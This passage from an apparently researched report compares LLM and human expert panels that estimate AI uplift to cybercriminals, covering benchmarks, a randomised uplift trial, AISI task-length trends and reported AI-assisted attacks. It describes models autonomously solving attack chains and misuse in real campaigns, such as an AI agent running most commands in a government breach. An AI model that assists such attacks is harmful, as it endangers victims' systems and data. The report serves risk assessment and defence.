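The LLM panel's answers were also closer together than the human experts' answers. Human experts disagreed more about whether AI would persuade victims to pay than about most other steps, whereas the simulated experts agreed that it would make almost no difference. Human estimates of how well AI would help attackers spread through a network also varied widely, while the simulated experts repeatedly argued that a well-segmented network would stop them. The same model wrote all five personas' answers, so their agreement isn't equivalent to agreement among five people.

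Some LLM estimates fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. They should have risen or stayed the same, because the prompt specified that the hypothetical AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, as some experts' estimates did in the malware pilot. Murray and colleagues also consider it possible that the estimates reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their own ranking did.

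The estimator did better on other checks. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report that it could pick up signs of difficulty from task descriptions and responded sensibly when they changed the attacker's skill or the victim's defences. When they described the same AI models by their scores on two different benchmarks, the estimator's uplift estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These tests can expose an erratic estimator, but an estimator that consistently underestimated uplift could pass them all.

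### The nine attack scenarios

The LLM panel produced the results for all nine scenarios. The table compares the estimates for current AI (the best available in autumn 2025) with the baseline.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected annual damage | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud against smaller businesses | OC1 | Higher (largest increase) | Higher |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher | No improvement |
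| Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Higher | Higher |
| Flooding a bank or online business with traffic | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against a large firm | OC3 | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
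| Espionage against a weapons maker | OC5 | Lower | No improvement |

For phishing, the simulated experts argued that existing models could write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients. In the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the size of the uplift. The estimated damage was higher still for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. In the attack on the major electricity company, for example, the simulated experts thought current AI helped little with sophisticated exploits but expected the more capable AI to help.

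The two falls in damage are the strangest results. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations, which they think worked together. First, in the simulated experts' reasoning, current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Small reductions compound because the model multiplies its factors, so lowering four of them by 10% each lowers the total by 34%. But attackers don't have to use a tool that hinders them. The simulated experts' reasoning included the point that an OC5 attacker could probably limit the problem, yet the estimates still fell.

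The second explanation is that the LLM panel often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baselines, many of which had long upper tails that raised their means. For example, the small-firm baseline has a best guess of 10 gangs but, with firm limits, a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the number to 11 and gives a range of 8 to 14, the mean is 11. The model then records a fall of 19%, even though the expert predicted a rise of 10%.

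Murray and colleagues found that this problem also lowered individual factors in the data theft, password-selling and traffic-flooding scenarios, where the total still rose because increases in other factors outweighed it. The estimated increases in those scenarios are therefore probably too small. Keeping the baseline's range and asking only for the change due to AI would avoid much of the distortion.

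Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. Because the factors multiply, a factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI doubles the number of attackers and makes success 1.5 times as likely, the shares are ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln 1.5), or 63%, and 37%. No factor dominated across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. But the LLM panel differed most from the human one on quantities like these, so this finding may reflect the use of LLMs as estimators more than the behavior of attackers.

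The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on target uplift. The estimated number of ransomware gangs attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed, so there was no sign of gangs moving to bigger victims. The estimated number of attackers targeting major electricity companies rose as AI improved, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on regional companies.

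The estimates for current AI soon went out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Murray and colleagues had already advised against using their exact numbers for decisions. They thought the results could still help with making comparisons and setting priorities, but the two falls in damage show that even the direction of an LLM estimate can be wrong.

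### Predicting benchmark scores

No one can check an estimate of uplift directly, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on published benchmark scores. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to predict it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the AI agents. The scores came from Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents write attacks on 1,507 known flaws in open-source software.

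The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On Cybench, the average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1.

Memorization explains little of the models' accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without giving the models any other information, the average errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points. The other two benchmarks were released after both models' training data ended.

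The researchers also removed parts of the evidence to see what the predictions depended on. When they made the agents and the benchmark anonymous, the correlation on Cybench dropped to around zero or below. Restoring the agents' names and descriptions brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark helped less. On BountyBench, the correlation was still about 0.82 with anonymous numbers, because that benchmark gives each agent three scores and the panel could find patterns in them.

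So the panels did use the evidence, but the test was fairly easy. On Cybench, the panel saw the scores of 15 other agents and had to place the 16th among them. Someone who knew roughly which models were newer or stronger could do quite well. On BountyBench, averaging the other agents' scores on the same type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers compared the panels with the average of the other scores. That rule always gives a correlation of −1, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. A rule based on the models' release dates would have been a more demanding comparison.

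A simulated expert can also give a plausible argument for a bad prediction. In Lorenz and Fritz's example of informed reasoning, one predicts about 30% for GPT-4o, arguing that it is clearly stronger than o3-mini, which scored 22.5%. That belief is false for hacking, since GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench, according to Murray and colleagues.

### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz next gave their panels the questions from the malware pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of Group A, the pilot's more worried group, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points. The two human groups' answers had differed by 16.6 points.

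An LLM panel can hardly fail a test like this when the humans disagree so much, because most plausible answers will be close to one group or the other. The estimator that Murray and colleagues tested also agreed closely with one of the pilot's groups, but apparently the more conservative one. Different LLM panels have therefore matched opposite sides of the same dispute. This may be informative about the models and prompts, but it is not evidence of which side was right.

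The choice of language model affected the answers more than the choice of persona. On the ransomware questions, different personas running on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. On the malware questions, replacing all five specialists with identical superforecasters changed the average answer by only 2 to 3 points.

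The largest differences were again in the quantities. The table shows the panels' final medians for the small-firm ransomware attack, assuming an AI that can solve the hardest task. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
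| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough total, but the Opus 4.1 panel's total is about 19 times the GPT-5.1 panel's and 13 times the human figure. Murray and colleagues' LLM panel, by contrast, had given lower quantities than the humans, so language models don't always estimate conservatively. Lorenz and Fritz used adapted versions of the same personas, so the personas' apparent lean toward low uplift can't be the main explanation for Murray and colleagues' low figures either.

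Both LLM panels gave the same reasons for a limit on the number of gangs, such as police action and a crowded criminal market, but the GPT-5.1 panel put that limit at about three times the baseline and the Opus 4.1 panel put it at about 18 times. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 human and LLM explanations by the kinds of argument they contained. After they accounted for which panel had answered which question, the kinds of argument explained only another 2% of the variation in the estimates.

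They found a similar pattern outside cybersecurity when they used LLM panels to repeat a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The LLM panels' estimates were closer to the human ones at low warming and over short periods than in more distant forecasts. For 2300 under high warming, the two LLM medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In AI uplift, the comparable long-range question is what attackers will do with AI far more capable than today's, and this is the question a regulator would most like help with.

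### The ransom question

One of the largest gaps between the human and LLM panels came from how they read a question, not from their views about AI. The ransomware questionnaire stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. It then asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks. Taken literally, this includes victims who pay nothing, so the baseline is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The human experts evidently thought the question was only about victims who pay.

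In each LLM panel, four of the five personas started from about $165,000 and one from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to make clear that it asked about victims who pay. The table shows the first-round medians under both wordings.

| Panel | Weakest AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | $180,000 | $220,000 |
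| GPT-5.1, restated | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, original wording | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1, restated | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

The new wording brought all ten simulated experts' estimates for the weakest AI within 6% of $550,000. A gap remains for the strongest AI because Opus 4.1 tends to estimate larger effects from AI, as it also did for the number of gangs.

The restated question makes the panels comparable, but the damage model uses an average over all successful attacks, so an analyst still has to multiply the new answers by the chance of payment. Without that step, the model would use $550,000 instead of $165,000. Multiplying an answer that already included the non-payers would make the figure too low, at about $50,000.

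The second round made the confusion worse in one panel. The mediator told the Opus 4.1 panelists that their estimates for the weakest AI ranged from $170,000 to $575,000, with a mean of $254,000. Only the panelist who had answered $575,000 had read the question as the human experts had. It decided it was an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000, which made sense under neither reading. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and pointed out that the others might be mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Anonymity had removed any pressure from rank or reputation, but one panelist still conformed after seeing a summary of the estimates.

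Lorenz and Fritz found the two possible baselines only in the Opus 4.1 panelists' reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before its answer. The written reasons never mentioned them, so anyone who read only those reasons would have concluded that the panel estimated ransoms to be low.

This suggests a modest use for LLM panels. Organisers could run one on a draft questionnaire before the human experts see it and check whether the first-round answers fall into separate clusters. This would have exposed the problem with the ransom question for a few dollars. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the spread of first-round answers and disagreement between base models as signs of uncertainty, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

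### From benchmark scores to uplift

Lorenz and Fritz argue that nobody should trust an LLM panel's estimates of risk unless the panel predicts benchmark scores accurately and responds to evidence. They accept that passing both tests doesn't prove the estimates right. This is a reasonable position, and their own results illustrate the limitation. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted benchmark scores about equally well, yet their final estimates of the number of gangs differed by a factor of 6.5. At least one estimate must be badly wrong, and the benchmark test can't show which.

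Predicting an AI agent's hidden score requires different knowledge from estimating uplift. For the score, a panel has to place the agent among others with known scores. Estimating uplift requires knowledge of what limits real criminals and whether AI removes those limits, and the panel has no similar gangs with known results for comparison.

Skill at forecasting real events is somewhat closer to what estimating uplift requires. Lorenz and Fritz cite research finding that language models were approaching the accuracy of human crowds on such questions by 2024. Murray and colleagues point out that a model needs only to match human forecasters to be useful, since it is much faster and cheaper. But forecasters can learn from events with known outcomes, and most estimates of uplift are never corrected in this way.

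A more relevant test would use seed questions about unpublished uplift trials to compare several base models with human experts. The models would need to answer before the results came out and without internet access, since a model that had seen the results could get a perfect score without making any judgments.

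## How expert estimates compare with benchmark scores, uplift trials and later events

AI companies test a new model, decide whether the results put it over a threshold, and add safeguards if so. They seldom ask a panel of experts how much damage the model would do. Testing against thresholds is the main alternative to expert elicitation, and it involves more judgment than it seems to.

### From a test score to a verdict

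The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described the usual steps for cyber risk:

1. The company writes down a threshold, usually a capability. Amazon's is help that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Meta's thresholds instead describe outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network.
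2. It tests the model on hacking tasks, simulated networks and sets of questions, and may also have security specialists probe it.
3. Staff consider all the results together, because one test rarely settles whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. If they think it has, the company adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, block them with filters or limit access to vetted customers.

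The verdict is a yes or a no, with no figures for attackers' success rate, the number of victims or the amount of damage. Murray and colleagues object that a company that hasn't estimated the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether they are sufficient. Testing each ability separately can also miss the combined effect of modest help with several steps of an attack.

Developers rely on judgment mainly at the third step. Several thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum acknowledges that each developer has to decide what these words mean. It also considers it an open question how test results translate into risk. The company's staff therefore have to infer risk from test results, as an expert panel would, but they don't have to write down individual estimates. An outsider can't tell whether they all expected an uplift of 10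 percentage points or half expected 2 and half expected 40.

The Forum argues for capability thresholds on the grounds that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. The worm survey supports this, since two questions about the total risk gave baseline figures that differed by a factor of six to ten. But most of the companies' thresholds concern help for less skilled attackers, and the Forum does not settle how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one group. A model of expected damage can compare them because it expresses both in dollars.

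### Where scores and estimates diverge

A large rise in a benchmark score can correspond to a small rise in experts' estimates of attackers' success. In the malware pilot, the more sceptical group put the criminals' chance of success at about 27% with a model that could solve only the easiest task and 38% with one that could solve the hardest, a difference of about 11 percentage points across nearly the whole range of the benchmark. The rise can also be small when experts are not sceptical, because a step that already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve.

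A small rise in benchmark score can also accompany a large rise in risk. In a ransomware attack with nine steps, making each step 5% more likely to succeed makes the whole attack 1.55 times as likely to succeed. A model may also learn to do the one thing that had been stopping attackers, such as developing an elite exploit, and that newly solved task could raise risk more than the previous twenty did.

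Murray and colleagues also found that the human ransomware panel's estimates rose faster from the easiest BountyBench task to the hardest than across the Cybench tasks. They suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to the risk factors it was paired with, or that its five tasks may just cover a wider range of difficulty, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. By October 2025, the best AI systems had solved more than half of Cybench but only 12.5% of BountyBench, so the hardest BountyBench task was probably further beyond their abilities than the hardest Cybench task.

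If BountyBench is more relevant than Cybench, progress on it is a stronger warning. But if its tasks only cover a wider range, the faster rise is a result of which tasks the researchers picked, and a wider selection from Cybench might have produced it too.

The study's design allows a third explanation. The researchers generally used BountyBench for factors that involve exploiting software in real working environments, and Cybench for those that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. If the experts thought AI would help more with exploitation, their estimates would have risen faster for those factors whichever benchmark was used. The panel didn't estimate any factor under both benchmarks, so its answers can't be used to distinguish between the three explanations. Swapping the benchmarks for half the experts would help, as would choosing tasks that took people similar times to solve.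 BountyBench has no human solve times, so researchers would first have to collect them.

### What happened when people used the models

RAND's randomised trial tested uplift on people, which benchmarks and expert panels don't do. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants eight hours to work on challenges that made up three complete attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, attacking operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in security. The AI group used chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

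Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither the differences in speed nor most of the differences in completion rate were statistically significant.

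A statistically non-significant result can still be compatible with a large effect. Suppose the participants had split evenly into four groups of about 39, and 20% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it. The 95% interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points, so the trial could not have ruled out either no effect or a very large one. The speed figures are even harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower and hide part of the benefit.

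Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices basic skills, motivation or both, rather than an equal boost on every task. This kind of help may affect the number of attackers more than the success rate of existing gangs. A trial with recruited participants can't measure how many people would take up crime.

Refusals also held the AI group back. Half of its members had a request refused, and 40% of those members needed three or more follow-ups. The elicitation studies mostly assume that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, so their estimates should be higher than the trial's, other things being equal.

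The pilot's experts estimated that 2024 models raised a criminal group's success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. The trial's results for the easiest chain are similar in size. This is only loose agreement, because the trial used newer models, different tasks and participants who were not criminals, and its estimates were very uncertain. The trial doesn't show that the experts were right, but it gives no reason to think they were badly wrong about chatbots.

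The results were different when Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act as agents, typing commands and running software themselves. Their prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The models solved every challenge for less than $20 in total. One model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

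Estimates tied to benchmark tasks should stay useful for longer than the results of an uplift trial, but only while new and old models still get different scores on the benchmark.

### What happens when a benchmark saturates

Cybench can no longer do this. The table combines scores that Murray and colleagues cite with later ones from Anthropic. The tests used somewhat different set-ups, so small differences in scores mean little.

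| Model | Date of release or test | Cybench | BountyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 20% | 5% |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3-high | 2025 | | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Autumn 2025 | 55% to 60% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 100% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | |

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench tasks, and the model succeeded every time. The company concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about its best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists four other cyber capability tests but no Cybench score. No BountyBench score above 12.5% appears to have been published since 2025.

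Once a benchmark saturates, every better model gets the same estimate. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have perfect Cybench scores, so the pilot's curve gives both a success rate of 40% to 65%. But Mythos Preview is much more capable against real software. When Anthropic gave the models a set of crashes in the Firefox browser's code to turn into working exploits, Opus 4.6 could use only one of the underlying bugs, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview used four. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the known flaws, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

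When estimating for the hardest task, the experts were supposed to imagine a model that could just manage it and usually failed at anything harder. For a far more capable model, their estimates are at best a lower bound. In the ransomware study, half of the risk factors depend on Cybench and half on BountyBench, so an analyst who used the latest published score on each would be combining the abilities of a 2026 model with those of a 2025 one.

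The pilot's two groups disagreed about what a model that reliably solved hard competition tasks would be like. Such models now exist, so the organisers could reconvene the groups, show them how Opus 4.6 performs on real software, and ask for new estimates. They could also link the old curve to a newer test by using models with scores on both, although a perfect Cybench score doesn't show how far above the old scale a model is.

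### Measuring how long a task AI can complete

Scores based on task length can in principle keep rising, as long as testers add longer tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

These measurements also rely on expert judgment. AISI timed human experts completing over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. If all the estimates were double the true times, every result that depended on them would be double its correct value, but the rate of progress would look the same. If the experts got 15-minute tasks right but overestimated eight-hour tasks by a factor of two, one of the apparent doublings between those lengths would be due to the estimation error.

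The timed tasks could serve as seed questions. AISI could ask its experts to estimate the times for those tasks before they see the results, then use Cooke's classical model to weight their estimates for the other tasks. The experts would need to give ranges as well as single figures.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

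Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview appeared just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six AISI tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt.

AISI's scale is also close to the highest capability it can measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, and without this limit the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. The limit keeps results comparable, but they understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

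Experts would still have to convert even a perfect measurement of task length into an estimate of harm. An eight-hour task on an undefended system differs from an eight-hour attack on a company that may notice in the first ten minutes. Experts would need to estimate how often attackers would complete such an attack, how many would try and what they would gain.

### Forecasts that events overtook

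In the worm survey, Halstead and Righetti also asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. They now say both forecasts "appear conservative". During the survey, models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at turning them into exploits. About three months after the last responses, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was far better at exploits.

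Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met their condition, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. A median of 2031 also leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, and an expert who gave 2026 a 15% chance would not have forecast badly just because AI met the condition that year. Even so, experts and superforecasters seem to have erred in the same direction, and averaging their answers would not have corrected that.

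Other ways of predicting AI capability did no better. AISI's fitted trends also underestimated the new models, although AISI doesn't present them as forecasts. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help. AISI has since found that a version of Mythos Preview can complete both of its simulated attacks on company networks. It finished the harder one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The report's general conclusion was out of date within months, although the simulated networks had no active defenders and three successes in ten attempts is hardly reliable.

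Misuse by real attackers provides some evidence about the worm survey's condition. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for new vulnerabilities around the clock. The operators are close to the kind of attacker the condition describes. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Using models less capable than Mythos, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and developed working exploits for several kinds of network equipment. The survey's condition is more demanding because it requires elite exploits, and one group is little evidence of what a quarter of such hackers could do.

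An error about timing doesn't invalidate the survey's damage estimates, because those were conditional on the capability existing. The error makes them more urgent, since a government that had planned to prepare for such worms by 2029 may have much less time.

### The attack-cost method

In their 2025 framework, Rodriguez and colleagues focus on the attacker's costs instead of success rates. They grouped real attacks into seven typical chains and looked for the bottlenecks where AI might make an attack much cheaper. They then built 50 challenges to test whether models could help at different phases of an attack.

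Suppose developing an exploit makes up 60% of an attack's cost and writing a phishing email makes up 5%. If AI halves the cost of the exploit, the whole attack becomes 30% cheaper, while halving the cost of the email makes it only 2.5% cheaper. A benchmark that gave both tasks the same number of points would hide this difference. Weighting tasks by cost also shows defenders where extra spending would do most to raise the attacker's costs again.

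This method also relies on elicitation, because experts have to judge how much each step costs. Those judgments are easier to make, since investigators can sometimes observe attackers' working hours. It is harder to estimate how lower costs would change the number of attacks. An attack that becomes 30% cheaper might become 10% more common or three times as common, depending on how many people the cost had deterred. The ransomware panel faced the same problem when it estimated the number of gangs and their attempts, and those were among the estimates its members disagreed on most.

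### AI in real attacks in 2026

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. In Murray and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of volume uplift, with less sign of attackers gaining new abilities.

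Public reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks are increasing. The public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists attacks in which investigators have said, or credibly suspected, that AI was used.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

These are counts of published reports, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder. Only about half of all cases in the database are rated as confirmed.

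The number of attacks attributed to AI depends heavily on what counts as AI use. According to ICT Business, IBM classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, most of them involving deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. A CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, gives a far higher figure, but for ransomware alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reports an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. That increase could occur without any more attacks overall if existing criminals started using chatbots. None of these figures can be compared directly with a panel's estimate of uplift.

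Data on how attackers use AI are more informative. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of each of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may account for some of this. About 84% of the attackers used AI to avoid detection, and 69% used it to develop malware and other tools. Only 6.5% used it to spread through a victim's network.

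This pattern differs from the nine-scenario report, whose LLM panel estimated the most uplift for gaining access, running malicious code and the final stage of causing damage. That final stage made up only 2.8% of the activity in Anthropic's data. Both findings can be true, because attackers may use AI most where it is convenient rather than where it helps most. In some scenarios, the report's models also left out evading detection, or assumed it always succeeded, to avoid counting it twice. They could therefore miss part of the benefit from one of the most common uses of AI.

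Much of AI's help also appears to replace things attackers could already get. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that most AI-assisted malware development involved well-known techniques, according to SecurityWeek. For a typical technique, 55 existing malware samples already did the same job. An attacker who can download a working tool gains some time by having AI write another, but probably little new ability.

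Individual cases suggest larger gains. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* describes one person who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 and gain access to 400 million records. Claude Code produced and ran about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised machines. The ransomware scenario assumes gangs of about ten people, so the number of gangs may be the wrong measure if one person can now do that much work.

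Anthropic describes uplift in its own cases in terms of speed, scale and depth, and concludes that individuals have run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Like the panels' estimates, that conclusion is an expert judgment about what would have happened without AI, but the analysts were judging a real attack and didn't give a range. Panels could also estimate uplift from real attacks. For example, organisers could describe the Mexican attack to experts without mentioning AI, and ask how many people and weeks it would have taken.

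### Why a 20% rise is hard to detect

The most direct check on the panels would be to see whether total damage rises as they predict. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* shows why this is difficult. It reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Its own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $500 billion consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence.

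If AI raised the estimated $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage by 20%, the extra $100 billion a year would reach the level at which some companies say they would add safeguards. But the estimate's uncertainty interval is nine times as wide as that increase. Using the same method every year would help, because errors that stay constant affect both years equally. Other errors change as victims become more or less willing to report crimes and as crime definitions shift. If each year's total had an independent random error of about 15%, the change between two years would have an error of about 21%, so a true rise of 20% could not be reliably distinguished from no change.

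Cybercrime also grows for reasons other than AI. The FBI recorded losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, an average increase of about 27% a year. An extra 20% from AI would be less than one year's usual growth. To isolate AI's effect, an analyst would have to know how much losses would have grown without it, which is again the problem of choosing a baseline. The effect could also be hidden if companies used AI to prevent as much damage as attackers used it to cause.

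One panel has nevertheless made forecasts that can be checked against official figures. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey in which AI experts predicted the losses the FBI would record under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
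| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Even the forecast for rapid AI progress implies that losses will grow only about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, more slowly than in the previous three years. The experts may have expected growth to slow for other reasons, or they may have underestimated the trend. Researchers will eventually be able to check the forecast for whichever AI scenario proves more accurate against the FBI's figures, but they won't be able to check the predicted difference between scenarios, because only one will happen. Much of the loss also comes from fraud, so the forecasts only partly reflect what experts believe about hacking.

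### Use by developers and regulators

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a cyber risk assessment based on Delphi, the IDEA protocol or Cooke's classical model. The Frontier Model Forum mentions expert consultations, surveys and workshops as ways to identify the worst possible attacks, but it bases decisions about thresholds on test results and staff judgment. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's September system card consists of capability tests, descriptions of safeguards and tests of those safeguards.

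Anthropic used a simple survey to help estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. It asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity, and the average answer was about fourfold. The company then estimated how far extra productivity speeds up research when computing power is also limited, and concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Cyber risk models similarly use an expert estimate of one factor to calculate its effect on the total. But the respondents in Anthropic's survey were judging their own company's product, and Anthropic doesn't describe any rounds of feedback or seed questions.

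Governments require companies to manage these risks but do not appear to prescribe how to estimate them. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. In Britain, AISI commissioned RAND's trial and uses expert estimates of task length, but its published findings describe what models can do rather than how much damage the models are likely to cause.

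Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. To comply, a developer would have to choose a baseline and a type of attacker, then either run a trial or ask experts to estimate the difference, because a benchmark score alone would not be enough.
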